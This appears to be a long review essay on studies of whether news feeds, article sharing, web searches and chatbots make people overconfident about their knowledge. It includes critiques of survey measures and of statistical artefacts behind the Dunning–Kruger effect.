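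On average, people who read the easy version rated their knowledge of Greece's problems only 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale than those who read the difficult version, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.67). But the effect varied with *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. People who enjoy it felt more knowledgeable after the easy version, while those who don't felt more knowledgeable after the difficult one. Weber and Koehler suggest that people who read superficially take jargon as a sign that an article is full of information, and believe they have absorbed it.

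The explanation is ingenious, but the study is too small to provide strong evidence for it. It could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations, so it might easily have missed a modest easiness effect. The researchers also measured need for cognition with just three questions, which people answered after reading the article, so struggling with "T-bills" could have influenced how they felt about hard thinking.

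The two lines of research may not conflict. Replacing a few abbreviations changes an article much less than rewriting a medical paper for a magazine. Scharrer's participants also judged the claims they had just read, while Weber and Koehler's rated their knowledge of a crisis that had been in the news for years. A clear explanation can convince readers that one claim is right without changing how much they think they know about the euro.

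### Sharing an article without reading it

Social media users also share news, often without reading it. Consumer researchers Adrian Ward, Frank Zheng and Susan Broniarczyk studied how this affects how much people think they know. In the first of their studies, published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology*, students could read, share or ignore a set of online articles. Students who read an article knew more about it and felt that they did. Students who shared an article also felt more knowledgeable about its subject, even if they had not read it.

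That study can't establish cause, because students may have shared articles on subjects they already felt sure of. The researchers then ran experiments in which some people shared an article and others did not. People who shared an article about preventing cancer came to believe they knew more about cancer, again whether or not they had read the article. The effect was stronger when people shared under their own names instead of an alias, with friends instead of strangers, and by choice instead of on instruction.

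Ward and colleagues infer that sharing acts as a public commitment. Someone who posts an article on cancer presents herself to her friends as knowledgeable about cancer, and then comes to see herself that way. Familiarity with the article would not explain why it matters whether she shares it under her real name or with friends, since the article is equally familiar in each case.

In one further experiment, the researchers had people read a beginner's guide to investing and asked some of them to share it. The sharers then took more investment risk in a retirement planning exercise that seemed unrelated. The exercise gave them no obvious reason to impress anyone, so sharing apparently affected how they made decisions. This makes it less likely that sharers merely say they know more to be consistent with having shared. However, taking more risk may be sensible for a young person saving for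 retirement, so the result does not show that the sharers made worse decisions than the others.

These experiments cast some doubt on the defence that instant experts are just expressing loyalty and don't believe what they say. A person may post an article about the protests in Kazakhstan to show sympathy, and posting it may then lead her to believe she understands them. The same finding might help explain why imitation feeds have such weak effects, since participants mostly scroll in private and nobody sees them take a position.

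### The results on one scale

Some of the disagreement between the studies shrinks when their results are put on a common scale. The table compares people who saw news on a topic with people who saw none. It gives each difference as a percentage of the full range of the measure, so one extra correct answer out of five counts as 20%.

| Study and topic | News seen | Change in self-estimate | Change in test score |
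| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anspach's team, modified food | Feed of previews | −1 | +4 |
| Anspach's team, modified food | Full article | +17 | +31 |
| Schäfer, sweeteners | Feed with six posts | +6 | +4 |
| Schäfer, sweeteners | Full article | +5 | +12 |
| Schäfer, internet law | Feed with six posts | +4 | +5 |
| Schäfer, internet law | Full article | +12 | +23 |

For the self-estimates, participants guessed their quiz scores in the American study and rated their knowledge in the German one, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. A feed changed both self-estimates and test scores by a few points at most, and neither consistently changed more than the other. Ruzzante and colleagues found a similarly small effect of 0.7 points on perceived knowledge. Full articles raised test scores by about twice as much as self-estimates, which suggests that reading an article increases people's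 knowledge more than their sense of being well informed.

The headlines about these studies exaggerated small differences and used the comparison that looks worst. People who see only previews do overestimate themselves compared with people who read the whole article, but usually not, or only slightly, compared with people who see nothing. The first comparison might matter to a reader deciding whether to scroll past a story or read it, but the claim that brief exposure *creates* overconfidence depends on the second.

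The stronger effects come from studies that varied something other than exposure. Ward and colleagues changed what people did with an article, and Scharrer and colleagues changed how the article was written. Seeing a headline may well do little by itself, while endorsing it in front of friends or reading a simplified account may do more. Some people may also react differently from the average, but the two studies that found such people pointed to different traits, need for affect and need for cognition, and each result came from one experiment on one topic. A large study that measured both traits beforehand could establish whether either matters.

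The favourable results for full articles depend heavily on what the tests asked. Schäfer and Anspach's team mostly asked about facts that the articles had supplied, where accuracy is most likely to rise along with confidence. Forecasts might give a different result. Suppose the woman in the Kazakhstan example is 50% confident about both past and future events there before reading, and is right half the time about each. The article makes her 85% confident about both, but she is now right about 90% of past events and 55% of future ones. She is then slightly underconfident about the past and 30 points overconfident about the future, and a quiz on the article would detect only the underconfidence.

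## Experiments with search engines and AI chatbots

Someone who reads an article about Kazakhstan and wants to know more can search the web or ask a chatbot. Suppose she answers 80% of a set of questions correctly while using a chatbot. A week later, without it, she expects to get 70% of similar questions right but gets only 45%. A friend who never looked anything up expects 40% and gets 35%.

Her answers were much better while she was using the chatbot. She also retained some knowledge, since she still beat her friend by 10 points. But she is 25 points overconfident about what she knows unaided, while her friend is only 5 points overconfident. The quality of people's answers, what they retain and how much they think they know can change by different amounts, and researchers have usually measured only one or two of these.

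### Looking up zips and feeling sure about tornadoes

*Searching for Explanations* (2015), by the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, tested whether using a search engine changes how much people think they know unaided. Some participants looked up answers to questions such as how a zip works, while others did not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, including why cloudy nights are warmer and how tornadoes form. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although looking up the first set of questions is unlikely to have improved their knowledge of the second. The finding rests on nine experiments, and Fisher later described the searchers' higher opinion of their own knowledge as an illusion.

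In some of the experiments, the researchers gave the comparison group the same kind of explanations that the searchers found, in case people without the internet had rated themselves lower because they had just struggled with hard questions. The searchers still rated themselves higher, even when the search engine returned no useful answers. Their ratings did not rise for questions that the internet couldn't help with, so searching apparently didn't make them more confident about everything.

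The searchers might also have rated how well they could explain tornadoes with Google's help. To check this, the researchers showed people brain scans with different levels of activity and asked which looked most like their own brain when answering such questions. Searchers picked scans with more activity, which suggests they were thinking of knowledge in their own heads, though choosing a brain scan is an indirect way to report how well they think they can explain tornadoes.

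These results fit the community-of-knowledge account, in which people lose track of which knowledge is their own. But Mattes and Pieschl (2022) point out in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* that Fisher and his colleagues never tested how well anyone could answer the questions, so the searchers may have rated themselves too high, or those who didn't search may have rated themselves too low.

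Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) found it in all four experiments in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations were more confident than people who only read the same ones. In the last experiment, some people who did not search saw a list of search results with short previews before they read the explanations, and they were as confident as the searchers. Eliseev and Marsh think a glimpse of the text makes it feel familiar when people read it. A list of results also reminds people how much information is available, so the community-of-knowledge account could explain the finding too.

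However, a conference poster by Bittner and Storm (2021), *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, reported no conclusive evidence that searching changes people's judgments of their own knowledge. A better-known failure, listed in FORRT's database of replications under *Google Effects on Memory*, is a 2018 attempt to repeat a 2011 experiment on the internet and memory. That attempt did not test the claim made by Fisher and his colleagues.

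Trying to answer a question before searching seems to make people less confident in their own knowledge. Flanagin and Lew (2022), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, gave 178 Americans 15 trivia questions. One group searched for the answers immediately, and another thought about each question for six seconds first. A third group wrote down their own answers, or said they had none, before they searched. Everyone then predicted how they would do on a similar quiz without a search engine. The third group predicted lower scores than either of the other two, which did not differ from each other.

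Flanagin and Lew mainly argue that people mistake the ease of a search for their own mental ability. Hamilton and Qi make a similar argument in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*. But searching immediately was the smoothest method, and people who did it did not predict higher scores than those who thought first. Flanagin and Lew also consider a simpler explanation, that writing down an answer shows people which knowledge is theirs and which came from the web. Nobody took the second quiz, so the experiment can't show which group's predictions were most accurate.

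### Answers written with the internet open

Mattes and Pieschl reused questions from Fisher's experiments and marked people's answers. Their 166 participants, mostly students and trainees, had up to 15 minutes to write an explanation. Each person answered one question with the internet and another without it. Participants rated their confidence that the answer would be good from 1 to 7, and two markers scored it from 0 to 7.

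Before writing their answers, people overestimated their marks by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it. After writing them, they overestimated by 0.55 and 0.25 points. The differences are small and the evidence for them is modest. Mattes and Pieschl used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, neither result would quite reach significance (p is about 0.06 and 0.07).

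These people judged answers they had written with the internet's help, while Fisher's participants judged what they could explain without it. Someone may overrate an essay she wrote while searching online and still know that she couldn't write it from memory. The two findings are compatible, but neither replicates the other.

Participants overestimated themselves partly because their idea of a good explanation differed from the markers'. When Mattes and Pieschl showed them the marking scheme, their confidence fell closer to their marks, although the quality of their answers did not change significantly. A participant who thinks two sentences are enough to explain how a heart pumps blood will get a lower mark than she expects if the scheme requires every valve, but she hasn't necessarily misjudged what she knows about hearts.

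Mattes and Pieschl also describe a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues that used factual questions, which leave less room to disagree about what counts as a good answer. Participants judged their performance more accurately without the internet, and using it made them more overconfident.

### Checking a false story

Guides to spotting false news often tell readers to search for the story online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In their first study, they showed 3,006 Americans popular articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging whether each article was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the articles at the same time, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

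Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles. Three further studies, in which the same people judged an article before and after searching, gave similar results.

| Study | Age of articles | Rise in share calling a false article true | Relative rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, separate groups | Up to 48 hours | 5.7 points | 19% |
| 2, same people twice | Up to 48 hours | 7.1 points | 22% |
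| 3, same people twice | 3 to 6 months | 6.6 points | 18% |
| 4, same people twice, COVID-19 stories | Up to 72 hours | 6.7 points | 20% |

Judging from the relative rises, people called roughly a third of the false articles true without searching, and around two-fifths after searching. In the second study, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

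Some people might have changed their minds on a second reading even without a search, and the studies that asked the same people twice had no comparison group to check this. The first study does not have this problem, and it found an effect of nearly the same size. It may understate the effect, because the researchers only encouraged people to search, and some may not have done so.

Aslett and colleagues attribute the result to *data voids*, topics on which a search engine has little reliable material. Reputable outlets often ignore a false story, and fact-checks take days or weeks to appear, if anyone writes them at all. Unreliable sites copy the story from one another and repeat its distinctive phrases. A reader who searches for one of those phrases finds several sites that agree, and may count them as independent confirmation.

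To investigate this, the researchers ran a fifth study in which a browser extension recorded people's Google results. Searching increased belief in false stories mainly among people who got low-quality results. Seeing reliable results was not linked to greater belief in false stories. The researchers randomly assigned who would search but not which results people saw, so those who got poor results may have typed different queries or already been more inclined to believe the story.

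Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories. Suppose it makes them 6 points more likely to call any story true. If half of the stories they check are true, the gains and losses cancel out. If nine out of ten are true, their accuracy improves:

0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 points

The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because searching consistently raised belief in true stories only when they came from low-quality sources. It had no consistent effect for mainstream outlets, where most people would presumably start. Aslett and colleagues measured belief in particular articles, not how much people thought they knew about a topic, so their results neither support nor contradict Fisher's.

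### How far people trust a chatbot's answers

A search engine returns several pages, which may disagree, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. The user often has little except the wording to judge it by. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines how well people judge such answers. In its main experiments, 301 Americans read questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and much stronger ones now exist.

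A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which users don't normally see. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, researchers can treat that as the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues compared this figure, and people's confidence in the same answers, with how often the answers were right. They sorted the probabilities into bands and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy, a measure called *expected calibration error*:

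error = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the mean confidence in the band and a_b is the share of its answers that are right. Overconfidence in one band can't cancel underconfidence in another. Dina, for example, was certain of two false claims and 50% confident in eight others, six of which were true. Her mean confidence equals her accuracy, but her expected calibration error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

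Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" in a second sense, for the difference between people's calibration and the model's. People can therefore have a small gap in this sense and still be badly overconfident, as long as the model is equally overconfident. The table gives the expected calibration errors in percentage points.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
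| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

With ordinary explanations, people's errors were much larger than the models' for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, mainly because people trusted the answers too much. For GPT-4o, the difference was only about 2 points. GPT-4o answered trivia questions, while the others answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so the questions rather than the model may explain the smaller difference.

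The researchers also chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so they included many that the models got wrong. GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of the questions selected for it, but 85% of a broader sample of 5,000. People who trust a chatbot too much on the selected questions might trust it about the right amount on ordinary ones.

People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for someone guessing. The models' own confidence scored between 75% and 78%, while people who read the ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The score is a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, applied here to people's judgments of answers that were not their own.

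In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than an answer with no explanation, but the extra text did not help them recognise mistakes. They had much less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure" than in one that began with "I am sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, so an answer worded as unsure counted only if the model's confidence was low. People's calibration errors fell for all three models, and their ability to tell right from wrong answers rose to between 65% and 69%. This was a simulation, and they picked the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data.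 But the improvement did not depend entirely on that choice. For GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 20.3 points, still well below 26.4.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to correct an answer even when they rightly doubted it. In the multiple-choice experiments, the answers they chose agreed with the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A news reader who doubts an answer can check it elsewhere, which these participants could not easily do.

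A model's expressions of doubt are also helpful only to the extent that it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews methods for measuring models' confidence and finds that, on realistic factual questions, they typically give a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 70% to 85% of the time. In a simulation where this figure is 71%, a model that gets a quarter of questions wrong has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut the error rate among the answers it gives to 5%. It would then answer about 38 of every 100 questions. Companies may be reluctant to sell such a cautious chatbot, and according to the paper most leading models seldom decline to answer.

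### Chatbots compared with web search

Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to people's belief that they understand a subject than to their trust in a chatbot's answers. In *Search or Chat?*, they randomly assigned 194 people to research a debate with either a chatbot, using the newer model GPT-5 mini, or a web search engine. The topics were school uniforms, vegetarianism, banning bottled water and whether social media is good for society. People listed arguments for and against before and after their research, then rated how certain they were of their opinion and how much they felt they had learned.

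| Average result | Chatbot | Search engine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Quality of reasoning, 0 to 4 | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Certainty of opinion, 1 to 5 | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Perceived learning, 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Minutes spent | 8.0 | 5.5 |

Chatbot users took longer, but the groups hardly differed in what they learned, how certain they were or how much they thought they had learned. The true difference in certainty is probably no more than about 0.2 points on the five-point scale, based on a rough calculation from the standard errors.

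The experiment can't show whether either tool made people more certain, because Yu and colleagues had no group that looked nothing up and asked about certainty only at the end. Most people have also heard arguments about vegetarianism and school uniforms for years. About two-thirds of participants in each group finished with exactly the opinion they started with, so a rating above 4 out of 5 may mostly reflect convictions they already held. Yu and colleagues suggest studying newer debates, where the quality of information might differ more between chatbots and search engines.

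Yu and colleagues cite experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants in total, in which people who read a language model's summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web. They also gave shallower advice about the topic, which others were less likely to adopt. This might widen the gap between confidence and accuracy if chatbot users feel as well informed as searchers do. But if they realise that they have learned less, as the people who followed a plain Instagram channel about the deep sea apparently did, their confidence could be lower too.

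A test of this would need one group to research an unfamiliar crisis with a chatbot, another to use a search engine and a third to look nothing up. A few days later, everyone would predict their scores on a set of questions and then answer the questions unaided. If the chatbot group overestimated its scores by more than the group that looked nothing up, the chatbot would have widened its users' calibration gap in the ordinary sense, even if they also knew more.

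## Surveys of opinions, knowledge and overconfidence

Surveys can reach thousands of people and record what they think after years of reading whatever they liked, whereas in experiments the researchers decide what people read or look up. Most surveys question each person only once, though, so they can't show whether someone's confidence rose within a day. They are more useful for checking some of the columnists' assumptions: that hasty opinions are firm, that people who follow the news overrate their knowledge, and that those who know least are the most confident.

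### Answers that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On policy questions, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when chance alone would have produced ten in 20. The answers from 1956 matched those from 1960 almost as well as they matched those from 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the match should have been weaker over four years than over two.

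Converse explained this by supposing that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random each time. If the share with a fixed opinion is s, the chance that a person takes the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2

however long the wait between interviews. For 13 people in 20 to take the same side, s has to be 0.3. The other 70% would have no real opinion on the question, only what Converse called a non-attitude.

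*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reanalysis of the same interviews, rejects the thesis that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that people's answers can vary over time even when they have an attitude. Someone mildly in favour of federal aid to schools might agree with a vague question one year and disagree the next without having changed her mind. Her answers would be as consistent over four years as over two, so Converse's pattern can't show whether she has a weak opinion or none.

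On either interpretation, her answer is a poor predictor of what she will say in two years. An opinion about Kazakhstan formed in a day may be just as short-lived, even if the person holding it defends it fiercely. But Converse's evidence covers which side people took, not how sure they were.

### Opinions on laws that nobody knows

In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act. There was no such act, but about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

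Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people about real but very obscure legislation, including the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. Roughly three in ten offered an opinion on that act. The share fell to about one in ten when the question explicitly allowed people to say they didn't know.

People asked about the Public Affairs Act had only its title to go on, and most declined to give an opinion even when the question didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. Many of the others evidently answered because they thought the interviewer expected it, since they stopped giving opinions when the question offered that option. Schuman and Presser thought that people guess from a law's name what it does, and then give a sensible answer about the law they have imagined. A farmer's daughter who supports the Agricultural Trade Act because she assumes it helps farmers has misunderstood the question, but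 her reasoning is sensible. She may not hold the view firmly, and the counts of opinions don't measure that.

### Confident errors

In a study from 2000, James Kuklinski and colleagues asked Illinois residents factual questions about welfare, such as how many American families received it and how much of the federal budget it took up. They also asked people how sure they were of their answers. Most people got the facts wrong, many said they were fairly or very confident, and those furthest from the truth were often the most confident. The researchers distinguished the *uninformed*, who know that they don't know, from the *misinformed*, who are sure of something false. They feared that many people were misinformed.

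More recent work by Matthew Graham suggests that fewer people are confidently wrong than surveys imply. Graham found that people hold many of their wrong answers about politics with little certainty, so these answers are closer to guesses than to convictions. When Graham again questioned people who had said they were 100% certain of something false about climate change, vaccine side effects or the number of COVID-19 deaths, many answered differently. People who had been certain of harmless, nonpolitical errors were about as likely to change their answers. Graham concludes that even a claim of complete certainty often reflects a guess based on mistaken reasoning, much like the belief that the Earth must be closest to the Sun in summer.

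The two sets of findings are compatible, because Kuklinski's respondents could have been sincerely confident on the day of the interview and still have given different answers a month later. The same seems plausible of an instant expert. Her confidence that evening is real enough to affect what she posts or whom she argues with, but in a single interview it would look like a settled belief.

### Do heavier news users overrate their knowledge?

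Cheong-Yi Park (1999), in *The Illusion of Knowing*, surveyed 212 adults in East Lansing, Michigan, in the days before the state's 1998 election for governor. They reported how regularly they got news from local television, newspapers and radio, rated how informed they felt about the election from 1 to 7, and answered 14 questions about the candidates. Park then calculated an illusion of knowing for each person:

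illusion = 2.14 × self-rating − number of correct answers

People who followed more news had a larger illusion, by 0.51 for each extra point on the seven-point scale of news exposure. But news exposure, age, sex, education and income together explained only 7% of the differences between people.

The result also depends heavily on the figure of 2.14, by which Park multiplied self-ratings to put them on the same scale as the quiz. For each extra point of exposure, self-ratings rose by 0.44, or 0.94 after multiplication. Since the illusion rose by only 0.51, heavier news users must also have answered about 0.43 more questions correctly per point of exposure. This figure is approximate because Park's two analyses controlled for slightly different things. Heavier news users therefore both felt and were better informed. If Park had treated a point of self-rating as worth one question instead of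 2.14, the illusion would hardly have grown at all.

Park's measure of news exposure was also weak. Its reliability was only 0.36, because people who watched a lot of local television news were not much more likely than others to read newspapers or listen to the radio.

Newer surveys focus on people who don't look for news. The *news-finds-me perception* is the belief that important news will reach you without effort, through friends and social media. For *I Feel Informed?*, Chang Sup Park and Mohammad Molla (2026) surveyed 2,058 South Korean internet users in August 2022 and 1,264 of them again in March 2023. Those who often came across news on social media by accident in 2022 were more likely to hold this belief in 2023 (standardised coefficient 0.350), and those who held it felt more knowledgeable about politics (0.251). Neither accidental exposure nor the belief was significantly related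 to scores on a political quiz.

People who sought out the news showed nearly the opposite pattern, tending to know more than others but hardly feeling more knowledgeable. Use of mainstream news media correlated at 0.39 with quiz scores but only 0.05 with feeling knowledgeable. For deliberate use of social media to get news, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.06.

Park and Molla report a correlation of just 0.08 between how much people felt they knew and how much they knew, and take it as a sign of poor self-knowledge. The correlation may also be low because the two measures covered different subjects. In the first wave, people rated their knowledge of matters such as party primaries, referendums and the workings of the National Assembly, while the quiz asked about North Korea, nuclear power, immigration, rural development and health policy. Someone could correctly say they knew a lot about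 referendums and still do badly on questions about nuclear power. The second wave used new questions for both measures, so the mismatch may have been larger or smaller.

In a German survey reported in *Informed participation?*, Schäfer and Schemer (2024) asked 1,670 people how often they used various news outlets, gave them seven political questions, and asked whether they agreed that they knew a lot about politics compared with most people. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each kind of news use went with each measure after allowing for the others.

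| News source | Quiz score | Perceived knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality newspapers | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Public television | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Tabloid newspapers | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Commercial television | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Social media | −0.03 | 0.11 |

Readers of quality newspapers and viewers of public television knew more and felt more knowledgeable. People who got news from social media also felt more knowledgeable but did not score higher, and Schäfer and Schemer conclude that social media creates an illusion of knowledge. The mismatch was almost as large among viewers of commercial television, who knew less than others but did not feel less knowledgeable. Quick, entertaining coverage may therefore contribute more to the mismatch than the device people get it on.

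None of these surveys can show that the news made anyone feel informed. People who already consider themselves well informed about politics may follow more political accounts and so see more news. An interest in politics could also lead people both to read more news and to rate their own knowledge highly. Researchers can adjust for that interest, but only as well as a couple of survey questions measure it.

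Park and Molla interviewed people twice, but that does not establish what caused the association they found. They controlled for political interest, but their list of controls does not include how informed people already felt in 2022. If people who felt informed in 2022 simply still felt informed in 2023, the survey would have found much the same association. Park and Molla accordingly describe their results as associations, not causal effects. In experiments that randomly assigned people to see news in a feed, perceived knowledge changed very little.

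### Is a little knowledge worse than none?

Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2020), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, concluded that overconfidence is greatest among people with intermediate knowledge, rather than among those who know least, as in the usual account of the Dunning–Kruger effect. They used 84,469 interviews from European surveys carried out in 34 countries between 1989 and 2005. Interviewers read out 13 statements about science, and people could answer "true", "false" or "don't know". The interviewers did not ask how confident people were, so the researchers inferred confidence from wrong answers, reasoning that people who recognised the limits of their knowledge would say "don't know" instead.

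Wrong answers were most common among people who gave a middling number of right ones. Negative attitudes to science also tended to peak in this group. In a 2023 article, Lackner, Gonçalves-Sá and others again found that people with intermediate knowledge were the most overconfident.

Guessing alone could produce this pattern. Suppose Paul and Rita don't know any of the 13 answers. Paul says "don't know" every time, so he gets none right and none wrong. Rita guesses every time and gets six or seven right and the rest wrong. Paul is placed in the group with the least knowledge and makes it look modest, while Rita is placed in the middle group and makes it look overconfident. Someone with 12 right answers can have at most one wrong. Wrong answers would therefore peak in the middle even if willingness to guess were unrelated to knowledge.

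Rita is arguably overconfident, since she could have said she didn't know. But she doesn't have intermediate knowledge, and she may have guessed only because she treated the interview like an exam. The European figures therefore only weakly support the idea behind the beginner's bubble, that learning a little about a subject makes people overconfident.

### Judging headlines

In *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (2021), Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues asked Americans to rate the accuracy of 12 headlines, eight from mainstream outlets and four from false stories, shown as they would appear on Facebook. The researchers scored each person by how much more accurate they rated the real headlines than the false ones. People then said where they ranked among Americans at recognising made-up news, from 1 (worse than 99%) to 100 (better than 99%). The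 two surveys began with 8,285 people, and the figures below come from about 7,000 of them.

On average, people placed themselves at the 69th percentile. The true average must be about the 50th, so people as a group overrated themselves. This is overplacement, the kind of overconfidence that columnists complain about in instant experts. But people compared themselves with other Americans, and someone who thinks she spots false stories better than most of her neighbours may still defer to a professional fact-checker.

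People in the bottom quarter put themselves at about the 63rd percentile, overestimating themselves by around 50 points. Those in the top quarter put themselves at about the 74th. Lyons and colleagues call this worrying because the people who most overrated themselves were more willing to like or share false stories. They were also more likely to visit websites known for false news. About 6.5% of people in the first survey visited one, and the most overconfident were around 6 percentage points more likely to do so than the least overconfident.

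However, the overconfidence score is a person's claimed rank minus their real rank, so people who are bad at judging headlines tend to get high scores. When the researchers entered the two ranks separately, only real ability clearly predicted visits to false news sites. Lyons and colleagues note that they measured self-rated ability with just two questions, and noise in the answers might have hidden its effect. Alternatively, people may visit such sites because they can't tell that the stories are false, regardless of how they rate their own ability.

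Ortoleva and Snowberg's surveys suggested that strong partisans may also be especially overconfident, and an experiment in Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2022) offers a possible reason. About 1,000 Americans estimated figures on subjects such as crime and immigration, choosing numbers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Since they considered both messages equally likely, neither gave them any reason to trust the source. They nevertheless thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their party. Someone who judges each day's news this way will become more confident in her party's version of the facts without learning anything.

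### How subtraction can create a Dunning–Kruger effect

The results of the headline survey show the same pattern as nearly every graph of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Actual performance rises steeply from the worst group to the best, while people's ratings of their own performance barely rise. Real figures show how much of this pattern can be the statistical artefact that critics describe.

McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, give an example from the pandemic. In an earlier study, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about COVID-19 and then rated their own knowledge of it out of ten. The bottom quarter averaged about 35% on the quiz and the top quarter about 55%. Both groups, like everyone in between, rated themselves at close to seven out of ten. Subtracting the scores gives

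bottom quarter: 70 − 35 = 35 points too high

top quarter: 70 − 55 = 15 points too high

Everyone gave the same answer, like the four students in the earlier example who all guessed 70. Yet the least knowledgeable people seem to have overestimated themselves by more than twice as much as the most knowledgeable did.

The problem is that the quiz score appears on both sides of the comparison. Researchers sort people by their scores, then look at a gap from which they have subtracted those scores. Let k be a person's score and s their self-rating. If the two are completely unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between the score and the gap is

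corr(k, s − k) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

This would be an extremely strong result by the standards of psychology, and a computer could produce it from random numbers.

How much luck adds to the effect depends on the length of the test, as a recent study of AI-generated videos illustrates.

### Judging AI-generated videos

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 Americans 18 short videos of everyday scenes, such as cats playing or people cooking. Half were real, and the researchers had made the rest with AI tools such as OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3. Beforehand, people guessed how many videos they would correctly identify as real or AI-generated and where they would rank among 100 American adults. After each video, they rated their confidence in their answer from 0% to 100%.

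On average, people expected to get 61.9% of the answers right and got 62.5% right. Their confidence in individual answers averaged 63.7%, only 1.2 points above their accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). By these two measures they were not overconfident as a group, but they ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high.

The average confidence rating of 63.7% may understate how confident people were. Each question had two possible answers, so someone who was guessing should have said 50%. But the scale went down to 0%, and some people may have used the low end to mean "no idea". If everyone had treated 0% as a pure guess and 100% as certainty, a rating of 63.7% would correspond to a probability of about 82%, nearly 20 points above their accuracy. The prediction made in advance does not have this problem, because it was a number of videos out of 18.

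The averages also conceal large differences between people. The table puts them beside the results for COVID-19 and headlines. All the figures are approximate.

| Survey and measure | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, own view | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, own view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 quiz, score | 35% | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Headlines, rank | 13th | 63rd | 88th | 74th |
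| Videos, rank | 13th | 59th | 90th | 67th |
| Videos, accuracy and confidence | 45% | 62% | 82% | 67% |

People in the bottom quarter of the video study were 17 points too confident, and those in the top quarter were 15 points too modest. Xue and colleagues describe this as consistent with the Dunning–Kruger effect. But 18 videos make a short test. If all 973 people had been equally good at it, luck alone would have spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points:

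√(0.625 × 0.375 / 18) ≈ 0.114

The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points. Comparing the squares of the two figures suggests that luck accounts for roughly 70% of the variation in scores and real differences in skill for about 30%.

On a new set of videos, then, each group would probably keep only about 30% of its distance from the average, so the bottom quarter would score about 57% instead of 45%, and the top quarter about 68% instead of 82%. The bottom quarter's confidence of 62% is about 5 points above its expected score, and the top quarter's 67% is about right. The calculation is rough because it treats every video as equally hard, but it removes most of the apparent difference in self-knowledge.

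Luck does not explain all of the study's results. People who used AI tools more, or who rated themselves as better at recognising AI-generated content, did better at the task, but they still overestimated how well they did. Older people did worse than younger people but did not expect to do worse.

### Asking about each answer

Researchers can avoid the subtraction problem by asking people how sure they are of each answer and comparing those ratings directly. The hospital visitors had rated their certainty about every question in the COVID-19 quiz, and those who knew least were considerably less certain than those who knew most, a difference that did not show in their overall self-ratings.

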